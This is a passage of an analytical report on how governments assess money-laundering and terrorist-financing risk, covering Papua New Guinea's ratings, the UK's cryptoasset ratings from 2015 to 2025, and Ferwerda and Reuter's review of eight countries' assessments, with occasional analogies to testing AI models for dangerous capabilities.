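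FATF reports that Vanuatu and Papua New Guinea both adopted standard operating procedures for terrorist financing cases and used practical training to test them. Vanuatu held a desktop exercise in which the organizers presented the law and the procedures to officials from the relevant agencies. The officials then applied them to hypothetical cases, going through each step and filling in the forms. Papua New Guinea intended to run a similar exercise.

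Rehearsing the response to an invented case is an easy way to discover that a form is missing, or that two agencies each expect the other to freeze an account. But the officials are given the case at the start, so the exercise tests their response and not their ability to notice a case. That ability matters more for a country whose main worry is undetected financing. A harder test would hide an invented case among ordinary transaction reports and see whether anyone picked it out. AI developers can also rehearse an emergency before they have had one, but a rehearsal that starts after the problem has been detected would have the same gap.

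### How the low rating held up

The APG's evaluators visited Papua New Guinea in October 2023. In the APG's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024), they accepted the low rating as reasonable because they found no public information suggesting that international terrorist groups were operating in the country or moving money through it. But they criticized the 2017 assessment for not discussing in detail either weaknesses specific to terrorist financing or the risk from neighboring countries, which was its main reason for staying alert. The financial intelligence unit's later studies of electronic transfers to and from some high-risk countries partly filled these gaps.

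The evaluators then gave these gaps less weight because of the country's "risk and context." This reasoning is nearly circular, because the low rating was based partly on the thin analysis it was then used to excuse. The evaluators also gave less weight, for the same reason, to most agencies' poor understanding of terrorist financing and the lack of cooperation between them.

The evaluators also considered the absence of investigations, prosecutions and convictions consistent with low risk. Yet they had found that the country relied entirely on its financial intelligence unit to identify cases, and that the police and prosecutors lacked the skills to pursue them. By FATF's own reasoning, the absence of cases under those conditions is very little evidence of low risk. The evaluators did not rely on it alone, however, and they gave the country the lowest available grade for its effectiveness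 in investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing.

The rating's effect on preparation is more worrying. Officials had attached a warning to the rating in 2017 and called for "very active review." Six years later, APG found that agencies paid so little attention to terrorist financing that they were reluctant to learn enough about it to prepare. The police and other agencies had no formal policies or manuals for such cases, despite the procedures that FATF had described in 2019. Perhaps those procedures had lapsed or had never reached the people who would need them. An update of the national assessment was under way, with no completion date. It drew only on crime statistics and firms' reports of suspicious and large transactions, which can reveal little about a crime that nobody is looking for.

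A low rating for one risk also did not determine how foreigners treated the country. RNZ's *Papua New Guinea one step away from being blacklisted* reports that after FATF later grey-listed Papua New Guinea, New Zealand's authorities considered all customers from the country "high risk."

### A narrow definition of weapons financing

Since October 2020, FATF has required countries and firms to assess the risk of proliferation financing as well. But it defines this risk "strictly and only" as failure to apply certain financial sanctions, or evasion of them. These sanctions oblige countries to freeze the assets of people and organizations on United Nations lists, and of anyone acting for them. When FATF wrote its guidance, the lists concerned North Korea and Iran.

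The ordinary meaning of "proliferation financing" is much wider and would include money for anyone, anywhere, to make, buy or transport a weapon of mass destruction. FATF acknowledges this broader risk and says that understanding it may help with the narrower one, but does not require countries to assess it. A government could therefore correctly report a low risk of proliferation financing, as FATF defines it, even if a group with no link to either country was raising money to build a biological weapon and held bank accounts in that government's capital.

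One practical argument for the narrow definition is that a supervisor can check whether a bank compares its customers with a list, while no such check exists for weapons programs in general. A negative result is also more informative under this definition, because a bank that has screened every customer properly knows that no listed name is among them. That knowledge is limited, because a listed entity can operate under other names, as the Foreign Trade Bank did through its front companies. AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to define a dangerous capability by what a test can measure. If they do, the rating can omit dangers that the test doesn't cover.

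Papua New Guinea again shows how little a clean record may mean. APG judged its exposure to weapons-related sanctions evasion to be relatively moderate, partly because it had had few links and little trade with North Korea in the previous five years. No bank or firm had frozen any funds, which the evaluators thought consistent with the country's risk. But while the commercial banks screened transactions automatically, other firms screened unsystematically, and supervisors did not test whether anyone's screening worked. The trade figures are evidence of low exposure, but the lack of frozen funds adds hardly anything, because poor screening could also explain it.

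The method was still new when FATF published its guidance in 2021. Only the Cayman Islands, Gibraltar, Latvia, Portugal and the United States had released proliferation financing assessments, and FATF's evaluation process had not yet examined any of these assessments.

### What could lower the rating

One objection to FATF's advice is that if a case raises the rating and the absence of cases never lowers it, ratings can only go up. Countries would then burden harmless customers with checks because of a danger that no evidence could disprove.

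FATF says only that an empty record does not necessarily mean low risk. It also lets countries exempt types of firms from assessing proliferation financing where there is a "proven low risk," so some evidence must be able to prove that the risk is low. The best reply to the objection is that an absence of cases counts as evidence to the extent that the authorities would have found a case if there had been one.

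Take two invented countries. In each, officials start by thinking there is a 30 percent chance that terrorist money regularly passes through. The first has capable investigators, who would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one case within five years if the money were there. In the second, the chance is 5 percent. Five years go by and neither finds anything. The probability that the money is there after all is

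0.3 × (1 − d) / [0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.7]

where d is the chance of detection. For the first country this comes to about 4 percent, and for the second about 29 percent. The same empty record has nearly cleared one country and told the other almost nothing.

The detection rate d is hard to estimate without local cases, but reviews in Malaysia and Australia suggest a way. Both traced the transactions of people whom the authorities already suspected or had arrested. The same approach could be extended to count how many of those people a bank had already reported. A country with no suspects of its own could ask a neighboring country for the names of suspects who hold local accounts, or it could plant test transactions. Either estimate would be rough and would not cover methods left out of the test. Even so, an estimate of 5 percent would stop officials from being reassured by a lack of reports.

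Facts about exposure can also lower a rating, because they reduce the initial 30 percent and do not depend on detection. Papua New Guinea's treatment of charities and other non-profit organizations may be an example. In 2017 officials called the sector's vulnerability to laundering and terrorist financing very high. They had no evidence of terrorist financing through it, but cited worldwide concerns and the lack of supervision. The Bank of Papua New Guinea's *Risk Assessment on Terrorist Financing through Non-Profit Organisations* (2022) then studied the sector separately, using a questionnaire, and rated the risk of terrorist abuse low. A 2023 update also rated it low, and APG agreed. The 2017 and later ratings measure different things, so the drop is smaller than it looks, but it shows that a country can reach a lower rating by looking more closely instead of waiting more years.

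The same calculation applies to AI, except that it depends less on whether anyone would notice a catastrophe than on whether a test would reveal a dangerous ability in a model that had it. If the test would miss that ability 95 percent of the time, a clean result provides as little evidence as the second country's five years without a known case.

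## Cryptoassets: a risk rated before and after it grew

Cryptoassets offer a rare chance to compare early risk ratings with what happened later. They are digital tokens, such as Bitcoin, that people can hold and transfer without a bank, usually leaving a record on a shared public ledger called a blockchain. The British government rated the risk of money laundering through them as low in 2015 and 2017, medium in 2020 and high in 2025. The reasons it gave each time help show whether the early ratings meant that cryptoassets were hard to abuse or only that the authorities had found little abuse.

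A case in HM Treasury's *National risk assessment of money laundering and terrorist financing 2020* (2020) shows how the method works. In February 2019, police arrested a man with £170,000 in cash. Messages on his phones showed that a network based in Dubai was directing him to collect money in the UK. He handed the cash to dealers who exchange cryptoassets in person, and they credited the value in Bitcoin to a wallet (a store of cryptoassets) that his controller held in Dubai, so nobody had to carry banknotes through an airport. Eight such exchanges moved about £1 million in six days.

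### Two low ratings

In October 2015, the UK published its first national risk assessment, HM Treasury's *UK national risk assessment of money laundering and terrorist financing*. It acknowledged that officials' knowledge was uneven. Law enforcement agencies knew most about cash-based laundering because they had spent years investigating it. Their understanding of newer payment methods was limited, but "on the basis of what is known" the risks there seemed lower. *Countdown to the FATF Evaluation*, from the British think tank RUSI, called the assessment honest, if "somewhat broad and superficial."

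Digital currencies, as officials then called cryptoassets, received the lowest rating of all the laundering channels, according to CoinDesk's *UK Treasury* (2015). The rating rested much more on a shortage of known cases than on low vulnerability. The Paypers' *UK treasury finds digital currencies pose low money laundering risk* (2015) reports that the Treasury was concerned about anonymity, fast payments and easy transfers abroad, but had too few case studies to draw solid conclusions. CTMfile's *Digital currencies pose less risk of money laundering* notes that criminals were already using digital currencies to trade drugs and firearms, though officials knew little about their use for laundering.

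A lack of knowledge did not always lead to a low rating. The same officials admitted to significant gaps in their intelligence about "high-end" laundering, in which the proceeds of fraud and corruption pass through banks, property and professional firms. Yet they judged that threat to be significant. The ratings probably differed because the market for digital currencies was far smaller than the British financial sector. Trillions of pounds pass through that sector each year, so even a small criminal share would be an enormous sum.

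In October 2017 the government again rated cryptoassets low risk for both laundering and terrorist financing because, according to CTMfile, there was still little evidence of criminals using them as an established laundering tool. CoinDesk's *UK Treasury* (2017) reports that the National Crime Agency (NCA) considered the laundering risk "relatively low" but believed that criminals were laundering small amounts in high volume. Those amounts could add up to a large sum, and three years later the Treasury still described the total as an intelligence gap.

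Cases were also scarce because, until January 2020, British law did not require cryptoasset exchanges, where most people buy and sell the tokens, to check their customers or ask where the money came from. Until November 2019, firms that sent suspicious activity reports had no code for marking a report as involving virtual assets. The government made its first two ratings without either source of evidence. The chance of detection was low, so by the reasoning of the earlier calculation about terrorist financing, the shortage of cases should have provided little reassurance.

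### Medium in 2020, high in 2025

In December 2020, the government raised both ratings to medium. About 5 percent of the British population owned or had once owned cryptoassets, up from 3 percent in 2019. The number of cryptoasset cash machines, which can turn banknotes directly into tokens, had risen from 35 in May 2016 to 271 in April 2020. Some of the weaknesses HM Treasury listed, such as hidden identities and fast transfers across borders, had already worried officials in 2015. The main changes were that more criminals were using the technology and that it had become easier to obtain.

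Officials raised the terrorist financing rating on much less evidence. They knew of only isolated British cases and had no evidence that terrorists had used cryptoassets to buy materials for an attack. They raised the rating because use was growing slowly, access was easier and more services could hide where the money went. So British assessors were willing to raise a rating before they had many cases, at least for a crime with severe consequences.

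The laundering rating rose to high in July 2025. By then 12 percent of British adults owned cryptoassets, up from 4.4 percent in 2021, according to research cited in HM Treasury's *National Risk Assessment of Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing 2025* (2025). The NCA estimated that illicit cryptoasset transactions linked to the UK totaled between $1.7 billion and $5.1 billion a year. Even the top of that range, about £4 billion, is well below the £10 billion or more that the agency thinks criminals probably launder each year through sham or mispriced trade. Cryptoassets had mostly given criminals an additional way to launder money, and there was little evidence that they had displaced older methods.

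The Treasury acknowledged that some of the apparent growth since 2020 may reflect better detection, because newly regulated firms had begun to file reports and investigators were paying more attention. But officials considered it "almost certain" that laundering had also grown, because legitimate transactions had grown so much. They could have made the same inference in 2017, since it requires figures on legitimate use rather than a record of convictions.

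The terrorist financing rating stayed at medium in 2025 because the use of cryptoassets for that purpose had grown less. A man convicted in 2021 had converted about £55,000 into Bitcoin to help Islamic State supporters leave camps in Syria. The early increase to medium looks reasonable in retrospect, although a few known cases are weak evidence either way.

| Date | British rating | Known criminal use | Regulatory response |
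|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Low for laundering and terrorist financing | Trade in drugs and firearms; few laundering cases | No legal duty for exchanges to check customers |
| October 2017 | Low for both | Small sums laundered in high volume; little evidence of established use | Still no such duty |
| 2018–2019 | Low for both (unchanged) | Cash couriers and in-person Bitcoin dealers | FATF extends its standards to cryptoasset businesses |
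| January 2020 | Low for both (unchanged) | Money mules using cryptoasset cash machines | UK requires registration, customer checks and suspicious activity reports |
| December 2020 | Medium for both | Growing use in laundering; isolated terrorist financing cases | Existing firms have until January 2021 to register |
| July 2025 | High for laundering, medium for terrorist financing | $1.7–5.1 billion a year in illicit transactions linked to the UK | UK has required firms to share sender and recipient details since 2023; wider financial rules planned |

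### Regulation came before the higher rating

As the table shows, the UK began regulating exchanges on January 10, 2020, while its latest published rating was still low, and raised the rating eleven months later. This order is odd for a risk-based system, in which the assessment is supposed to guide the response. The pressure to regulate came from abroad. FATF had extended its standards to the sector in 2018 and 2019, and the EU had included exchanges and wallet providers in its Fifth Anti-Money Laundering Directive.

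Korea followed a more logical order, in which a 2018 assessment rated virtual assets a high-risk vulnerability and this led to regulation. The Netherlands was also more concerned than the UK. WODC's *Dutch National Risk Assessment on Money Laundering 2019* (2020) ranked cryptocurrencies among the country's greatest laundering risks, alongside underground banking and offshore companies. For that ranking, experts judged the possible impact of each laundering method and how well existing policies could counter it. Experts can make such judgments before there are many convictions. However, the Dutch and British results are not strictly comparable, because the Dutch ranked laundering methods while the British rated whole sectors.

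Since the rules took effect, British firms have struggled to meet them. By April 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the sector, had received 368 applications for registration, and 86 percent of the applicants had fallen short of the required standard. The number of registered firms rose from four at the end of 2020 to 48. The UK itself did not adopt FATF's "travel rule," which requires a cryptoasset business to collect and share information about the sender and recipient of a transfer, until September 2023.

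HM Treasury considers that many other countries still have weaker cryptoasset rules than the UK, or none at all. This matters for the UK because criminals appear to be moving to less regulated exchanges, possibly in response to tighter rules in the UK and elsewhere. British customers can reach offshore exchanges by disguising their location online.

### How the formula treats missing cases

The British scoring method helps explain why the rating rose late. Assessors add up a sector's vulnerabilities and multiply the sum by its "scale," meaning how often criminals use the sector. They then multiply the result by a factor for protective measures, which lowers the score if the measures are strong and raises it if they are weak:

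risk = sum of vulnerabilities × scale × mitigation factor

Suppose a new sector has vulnerabilities that add up to 15. Officials know of hardly any abuse, so they set scale at 1, and because controls are poor they set the mitigation factor at 1.2. The score is 18. Some years later the vulnerabilities are the same and better controls have lowered the mitigation factor to 0.9, but known abuse has raised scale to 4. The score has tripled to 54 even though the sector is better protected. These numbers are invented, but cryptoassets followed a similar path between 2020 and 2025, when their rating rose despite more active supervision and policing.

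HM Treasury also changed the wording of its method. In 2015, it aimed to estimate the relative likelihood that the threat of laundering would materialize in a sector. By 2020, it defined likelihood as how much laundering it judged to be "actually happening." Even a very accurate estimate of current laundering can fail to predict future laundering, although the 2020 model did account for criminals' intentions and abilities.

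The European Commission's formula, which adds threat and vulnerability, would have rated digital currencies high in 2015 even with the lowest threat score, if its experts had considered them highly vulnerable. But banks might then have refused accounts to lawful start-ups to prevent what may have been very little laundering.

### A condition with no number

The 2015 rating is better judged by whether officials stated what would change their minds than by the market's later growth, which alone does not make the rating a mistake. The government was ranking sectors against one another, and it warned that a low rating did not mean there was no laundering. If few people in Britain held digital currencies, criminals would have had trouble hiding large sums among their transactions.

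According to CoinDesk, the 2015 assessment warned that the risk could rise "if the use of digital currencies was to become more prevalent" in the UK. The 2017 edition also predicted that the risk would grow with wider use. Officials had identified the right cause years before they raised the rating, so they showed more foresight than the "low" rating suggests.

But the warning did not specify how much use would be enough, who would measure it or what would happen next. A more definite version could have been tied to the number of cash machines, which grew almost eightfold between May 2016 and April 2020. At a steady pace, that means doubling about every 16 months. If the Treasury had promised to reconsider the rating at each doubling, the first review would have been due around September 2017, just before the second national assessment. Officials might still have chosen a low rating, but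 they would have had to explain why easier access did not matter. Another review would have been due in early 2019, almost two years before the rating changed.

Such a trigger would need more than one indicator. The number of crypto cash machines advertised in the UK later fell to zero because the FCA had approved none and was shutting down illegal ones, but the laundering risk rose. An official who tracked only the machines would have wrongly concluded by 2024 that the risk had fallen. Ownership surveys and estimates of illicit transactions would have corrected that error.

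The schedule caused a further delay. Four years and seven months passed between the third and fourth assessments, and the latest published national rating remained medium throughout. The law requires supervisors and firms to update their own assessments, but a bank that relied on the national rating would have been using one based on conditions in 2020.

The low rating officials gave letting agents in 2025 has some of the same weaknesses. It covers about 500 firms that handle rents of at least €10,000 a month. Officials lowered the rating because the firms and their supervisor understood the rules better, and investigators had found very few suspected cases. But the extent of laundering is unknown, and the statistics do not separate suspicious activity reports about lettings from those about property sales. In one inspection campaign, nearly half the firms visited had broken the rules. HM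 Treasury says to watch for wealthy foreigners starting to rent luxury homes to avoid a public register of overseas property owners but, as with digital currencies in 2015, it does not say how much of this would raise the rating.

### AI as an emerging laundering risk

In the 2025 assessment, officials discussed criminal use of AI in a chapter on risks that cut across industries but did not rate it. They did not fully understand how launderers were using AI, but believed in July 2025 that such use was not widespread. Banks and investigators had already seen signs of criminals using it to commit fraud, impersonate people, recruit money mules and create "synthetic" accounts in the names of people who do not exist.

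Officials described three ways the problem could grow. Criminals could use AI to search social media for likely mules, for example by age or employment status, and then use chatbots to recruit them. They could generate faces to match stolen identity documents, or invent whole identities, to pass a bank's checks on new customers. They could also let AI manage many accounts so that each looked like an ordinary customer's, or flood a bank with small transactions to hide the illegal ones.

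FATF recommends scenarios like these for assessing terrorist financing risk where there are no known cases. Each describes how AI could make something launderers already do cheaper or easier. Recruiting mules takes time and effort, for instance, so a gang that automated the work could move more money with the same number of people. The scenarios are plausible, but officials attached no probabilities or amounts to them. Officials also expected AI to help banks detect forged documents and suspicious networks, but did not estimate whether banks or launderers would gain more.

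AI was an indirect factor in one of the actual ratings. Retail banks received a high rating for money laundering, mainly because they serve so many people and handle so many transactions. HM Treasury also cited the concern that criminals could use deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) to pass identity checks when opening an account online. More than 5,000 bank branches had closed since 2015 or were due to close, so fewer customers met a bank employee. Because the rating was already high in 2020, it could not show whether deepfakes had increased the risk.

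AI is in a similar position to digital currencies in 2015. Officials know that criminals use the technology for other offenses, but they know little about its role in laundering. Leaving the risk unrated is more honest than calling it low, because nobody can mistake a missing rating for reassurance. But officials did not state what would lead them to rate it, and in this respect the AI chapter is weaker than the brief warning about digital currencies ten years earlier. Luxembourg handled virtual assets better at a similar stage. It named them as an emerging risk in its 2018 and 2020 national assessments, which helped prompt a separate study of the businesses that deal in them, the Luxembourg Ministry of Justice's *ML/TF vertical risk assessment on VASPs*.

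A useful trigger for AI might be the share of mule accounts that criminals opened with a fabricated face or identity. Banks would have to look for these accounts and report them consistently, which they do not yet do even for ordinary mules. Between January 2022 and September 2023, 25 British firms closed the accounts of 194,084 suspected mules but reported only 37 percent of them to the National Fraud Database. A trigger based on that database would have missed the other 122,000 or so.

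## What reviewers found in eight countries' assessments

The Treasury has explained how it calculates its scores, so outsiders can see why the British cryptoasset rating rose late. Few governments gave such an explanation in their early national risk assessments. In *National Assessments of Money Laundering Risks* (2022), Joras Ferwerda of Utrecht University and Peter Reuter of the University of Maryland compared 11 of these documents from eight countries and concluded that none was a well-founded and comprehensive assessment. The World Bank published their study and arranged its peer review, but the research was independent.

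### The sample and the method

The countries were Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 11 assessments all appeared before 2020, with two each from Japan, the UK and the US and one from each of the others. All eight countries are on the International Monetary Fund's list of 29 places with systemically important financial sectors, and their regulators are among the most sophisticated in the world. The researchers were not looking for typical countries, and if these governments could not assess laundering risk well, few others probably could.

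For each assessment, Ferwerda and Reuter recorded the concepts, data sources, methods of analysis and outputs, such as a ranking of industries. They also interviewed people who had worked on the Canadian, Italian, Dutch, Swiss and British assessments. They relied mainly on published documents, which is a weakness because governments keep some of this work secret. Canada, for example, has an unpublished version with more sensitive results. Ferwerda and Reuter reply that they were judging governments' methods, and that a government has little reason to publish worse analysis than it has. That is a fair defense of most of their criticisms, but it is less convincing for the US assessment, which drew on about 5,000 closed cases but contained no tables about them. American officials may have studied those cases more carefully than the published report suggests.

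### Threat analyses that changed nothing

Every country except Japan included an explicit threat analysis, but they defined threats differently. Canada meant people and groups, such as professional launderers, while Singapore meant types of crime.

Switzerland was the only country where the threat analysis affected the ratings of individual industries. The Swiss used a formula based on features of suspicious activity reports, such as the amount of money and the country it came from. Ferwerda and Reuter consider the formula debatable, but it did connect the two halves of the assessment. Canada, Italy and the UK mentioned threat when rating industries but treated it as the same for all of them. If banks, casinos and lawyers all have a threat score of 3, their ranking depends entirely on vulnerability. Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore did not explicitly use the threat analysis in their conclusions,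 and the US did not rate industries at all.

No government defined "high risk". Canada gave that label to 16 of 27 sectors or products, and the UK to 3 of 12. These counts don't show that Canada was much more exposed, because it was rating inherent risk, before any controls, and the two governments had no common definition of "high". Switzerland rated six classes of institution as high risk while calling its defenses against laundering full, coordinated and effective. Both statements may have been true, but readers had no way to check. An escalation threshold that depends on the word "high" has the same problem, since whoever assigns the label also decides whether to escalate.

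Italy came closest to telling officials what to do, setting out which of four types of action deserved priority in each of 20 industries. The US listed laundering methods that were hard to detect but did not say which industries were exposed to them, so a bank supervisor could not tell which warnings applied to banks.

### Scores that nobody could reproduce

The Netherlands was the only country to describe its method fully, including the scripts for its expert workshops. Singapore did not describe its method at all. The UK said it had used a model from law enforcement, but Ferwerda and Reuter could not get a detailed description of it, either online or from British staff. In Canada, the team working on the second assessment did not know exactly how their predecessors had done the first, because those colleagues had left the department.

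This makes it hard to use the ratings to track a risk over time. If a risk scores higher in the second edition than in the first, it may have grown, or new officials may have scored it differently.

The European Court of Auditors found this problem in the European Commission's assessment of risks across the EU (*EU efforts to fight money laundering in the banking sector are fragmented*, 2021). The auditors examined three of the 47 products and services in the 2019 edition: electronic money, brokerage and private banking. Between 2017 and 2019, the average threat score for the three rose from 2.7 to 3.2, and the average vulnerability score from 2.8 to 3.0. The Commission weights threat at 40 percent and vulnerability at 60 percent, so the average risk score rose from about 2.8 to 3.1, which is "high" in both years. The auditors found that the Commission had not substantiated the changes, especially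 where its conclusions had become more critical. They could see that outside experts had commented on the drafts but could not connect the comments to the scores.

They also criticized the Commission for not setting priorities. It listed risks by profession instead of by seriousness, and did not say whether the risk in each industry had gone up or down. It could update the assessment between editions when an industry was changing fast, but had never done so. That may be the most serious omission for a risk that has only just appeared.

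The auditors also wanted more geographical detail, which can matter even within one country. Germany's national assessment gave dealers in goods, including art and antiques, a medium-high rating, but according to FATF, Bavaria judged the risk on its own territory to be low, given the size of the market and the kinds of customers and transactions. Governments were less critical of the EU assessment than the auditors were. Of the 20 that answered the auditors' survey, half called it very useful for their own policy and another 40 percent somewhat useful.

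### When experts disagree

Expert opinion was the main source of evidence in Canada, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK. Ferwerda and Reuter accept that it will remain important, since recorded cases are so incomplete, but they object to how officials collected it. Most of these governments did not use expert elicitation, a structured procedure that researchers have developed over decades for obtaining and combining expert judgments about uncertain quantities.

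In Italy, workshop participants had to reach consensus. A group may agree because its most senior member, rather than its best-informed one, has persuaded the others. Ferwerda and Reuter cite experiments from 1978 with ten groups of four people, in which combining separate answers worked better than discussion, although the participants trusted the discussed answers more. In Canada, the officials who wrote the assessment listened to the arguments and then chose which opinion to adopt. They did not mention this in the published report.

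The Dutch averaged the experts' scores. Those experiments support averaging more than they support consensus, but an average can hide disagreement. Suppose ten experts rate the risk from a new payment app on a scale of 1 to 10. The average is 5 if all ten say 5, but also if five say 1 and five say 9. In the second case, half the group may have seen something the other half has not, and somebody should ask them what it is. The Dutch reported the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary, but ignored it when drawing their conclusions. It would be 0 in the first case and 4 in the second.

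The Dutch procedure also counted impact twice. Experts first chose, by email, the ten threats with the greatest potential impact, and workshop participants then scored the impact of those ten. A common laundering method that no expert considered dramatic could have been excluded before the workshops began. Ferwerda and Reuter could identify this flaw because the Dutch had published their instructions to the experts. The most open government therefore received some of the most detailed criticism, which is a little unfair but helps improve the method.

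Some experts may know little about the subject they are asked about, such as a customs officer asked about casinos. Ferwerda and Reuter suggest testing whether an expert's answers are consistent. The expert judges where an attempt to launder $20,000 is more likely to be detected, comparing a bank with a casino, a bank with a property purchase, and a property purchase with a casino. Someone who ranks banks above casinos, casinos above property and property above banks fails the test, because those answers cannot all be right. Consistent answers can still be wrong, so passing the test is weaker evidence about an expert's knowledge than failing it.

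Officials should also question police and regulators separately. A drug investigator who watches dealers deposit cash may call banks the riskiest industry, while a regulator who sees how few reports lawyers file may name lawyers. Both can be right about what they see, so an average of their answers would not mean much. None of the assessments recorded how confident the experts were, though the Dutch did so in a later exercise for the overseas part of the kingdom.

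In World Bank workshops, the experts sometimes have to pitch their country to a criminal as a good place to launder money and recommend the best methods. According to Ferwerda and Reuter, this exercise has often produced more realistic conclusions than filling in the World Bank's spreadsheets. It seems well suited to a risk without recorded cases, because people who have never seen a crime can still work out how they would commit it.

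### Counting reports without counting transactions

Japan, Singapore and Switzerland looked for patterns in suspicious activity reports. Ferwerda and Reuter argue that this is the wrong starting point, because a pattern among the reports may simply be a pattern among all transactions. In their hypothetical example, money from the US accounts for half of Canada's reports but three-quarters of all transactions, so looking only at the reports would overstate the risk from the US. The table applies their percentages to invented totals of one million transactions and 1,000 reports.

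| | From the US | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| All transactions | 750,000 | 250,000 |
| Suspicious activity reports | 500 | 500 |
| Reports per 100,000 transactions | 67 | 200 |

A transaction from the US is a third as likely to lead to a report as one from elsewhere. Ignoring how common something is overall is called the base-rate error. Assessors could avoid this error by comparing the reports with a sample of ordinary transactions.

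Ferwerda and Reuter say that the US would be a low-risk country in this example. That is the right conclusion for a bank deciding which transfers to check, but not quite right for a government that wants to know where most of the dirty money comes from. If the reports were accurate and the sums similar, half of it would still come from the US. The reports are also only suspicions, and whether firms file them depends partly on what they gain or lose by doing so. An AI developer who counts banned accounts by country would also need to compare bans with the number of users, because the country with the most bans may just have the most users.

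Closed criminal cases raise a similar difficulty because they reflect both how criminals launder money and what the police choose to investigate. Japanese officials treated them as evidence of laundering methods, and British officials as evidence of police choices. Separating the two would require its own research project.

### Threats that move

FATF's method has assessors score threats and vulnerabilities separately before combining them. Ferwerda and Reuter use floods to explain when separate scoring works. New Orleans is likely to flood, so it spends heavily on levees. Washington, DC, is unlikely to flood and spends little, which leaves it more vulnerable if a flood comes. Both cities may be spending the right amount. Washington's weak defenses do not draw floodwater to the city, and New Orleans's levees do not divert it there, so an assessor can estimate the chance of a flood without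 looking at the defenses.

If Jefferson, a nearby community on the same river, raises its levees, more water may flow downstream to New Orleans. Jefferson's own figures will improve even if total damage across the region increases.

Money laundering resembles the second case, because launderers can choose where to go. If banks tighten their checks, some dirty money may move to less protected businesses, such as currency exchange offices. This is called displacement. The threat to an industry therefore depends on how vulnerable it is compared with the alternatives, and an assessor who scores one industry alone will miss changes that begin in others.

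The Commission's formula can show the size of the error. Suppose exchange offices have a vulnerability of 3 and a threat of 1, because launderers have preferred banks. Their score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2, or medium. The banks then improve their controls, launderers move to exchange offices, and the threat there rises to 4. The offices' score should be 3.4, or high, although they have changed nothing. Officials who rely on last year's cases will keep the score at 2.2 until new cases appear. The formula includes only the industry's own safeguards, not how they compare with those of its competitors.

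Displacement can also raise a single industry's residual risk above its inherent risk, which FATF holds is impossible. Ferwerda and Reuter show this by imagining an Italy where no industry has any controls. Launderers there might put €90 million through banks, which are fast and convenient, and only €10 million through casinos. Strict new rules for banks and moderate ones for casinos might change the split to €60 million and €40 million. The residual risk for casinos would then be four times the inherent risk, even though their controls had improved.

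If Italy instead removed controls only from casinos, the casinos might attract dirty money from around the world, perhaps more than their present turnover. An expert's estimate of inherent risk depends on which scenario the expert imagines, so Ferwerda and Reuter would ask experts to judge only the risk that actually exists. AI developers are in a better position because they can run a model without its safeguards and observe what it does.

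The argument is strong in theory, but Ferwerda and Reuter do not measure how much money moves, and displacement is not automatic. In Britain, criminals appeared to be changing cryptoasset exchanges but still using older laundering methods. Switching is probably easier between similar services than between very different ones. If so, displacement matters a great deal for AI misuse, because a user can try another model within minutes of a refusal. It matters less for loss of control, because an AI system does not choose which company's safeguards it must get past.

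Dirty money can also move between countries, so tighter controls in Luxembourg might increase the threat to Switzerland. *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* also considers the harm done abroad. An assessment of Macau's casinos should consider corruption and embezzlement in mainland China, even if the laundering causes little additional crime in Macau.

### Measuring risk in money

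Ferwerda and Reuter's most ambitious proposal is to replace relative scores with an estimate of the amount laundered:

risk = number of laundering events per year × average amount laundered per event

Suppose launderers use money transfer shops 10,000 times a year, moving $2,000 each time, and buy property 50 times a year for $1 million each time. The risk is then $20 million for the shops and $50 million for property, even though the shops have far more cases. Assessors can add these dollar amounts together, compare them between countries or break them down by region, which they can't do with scores from 1 to 10. They also don't have to define "high".

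Other fields usually calculate risk by multiplying the probability of a harmful event by its consequences. Ferwerda and Reuter replace probability with frequency because laundering happens hundreds or thousands of times a day. They replace consequences with the amount of money laundered because almost nobody has studied the consequences empirically. This assumes that harm is proportional to the amount, so a dollar from human trafficking counts the same as a dollar from tax fraud. That may be acceptable for a bank supervisor, who cannot do much about either crime, but Ferwerda and Reuter acknowledge that the difference matters to the police.

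The bigger obstacle is that most laundering is never detected. One estimate put the proceeds of crime in Canada at $47 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the federal police's estimate of $5 billion to $15 billion for money laundering. A ranking based on such figures might be no more accurate than one based on scores, but readers would at least know what the figures were supposed to measure, so later evidence could show that they were wrong.

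The proposal does not work for the most serious AI risks, because there are no past events to count and no flow of money to use as a measure of the harm. But Ferwerda and Reuter's reasoning gives some support to using FATF's vocabulary for AI. They suspect that FATF borrowed "threat" and "vulnerability" from terrorism research, where the terms fit better. A terrorist attack is rare and its damage is visible, so it makes sense to ask how likely an attempt is and then how likely it is to succeed. Both questions apply equally well to a biological attack planned with a model's help.

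### Posing as a suspicious customer

Some of the proposed remedies are more practical. Governments could publish their methods, including how they chose and questioned experts, and build databases of proven laundering cases. The Netherlands already has a database of organized crime cases, from which researchers have learned a good deal about criminal careers. Ferwerda and Reuter also want an international research center for laundering risk. One of their reviewers suggested a corps of professional assessors who would work in many countries, but they would lack local knowledge, and domestic agencies might not feel bound by their findings.

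The most useful idea for a risk without recorded cases is probably "mystery shopping", in which testers pose as suspicious customers to see whether the controls work. In a World Bank study from 2011, researchers emailed company-formation firms in several countries and asked for a shell company. Firms in the US and the UK were much more willing to break basic rules, such as requiring proof of identity, than firms in the British Virgin Islands and the Bahamas, even though those two places are notorious for financial secrecy. Consultants have tested banks in a similar way, by making odd-looking deposits to see whether the bank files a report.

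Such tests could help estimate the chance of detection, which an empty record doesn't show. Suppose testers make 50 suspicious deposits and banks report five of them. The estimated detection rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 22 percent. If the same banks reported 500 real schemes that year, the estimated total would be around 5,000, with a range of about 2,300 to 15,000. That range is wide, but even its low end is more than four times the number reported.

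The estimate holds only if the fake deposits resemble those of real launderers. Professional launderers are practiced at making their deposits look ordinary, so clumsy testers would make the banks' controls seem better than they are. Ferwerda and Reuter warn against expecting too much from the method. AI developers have the same problem when they hire people to try to extract dangerous help from a model, because a determined attacker may be more patient or more skilled than the testers.

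### Whether assessments have improved

Jean Pesme, the World Bank's global director for finance, welcomed the study in a foreword and hoped it would help countries improve their assessments. But he noted that the Bank's technical teams define and analyze laundering risk differently, and called the differences healthy.

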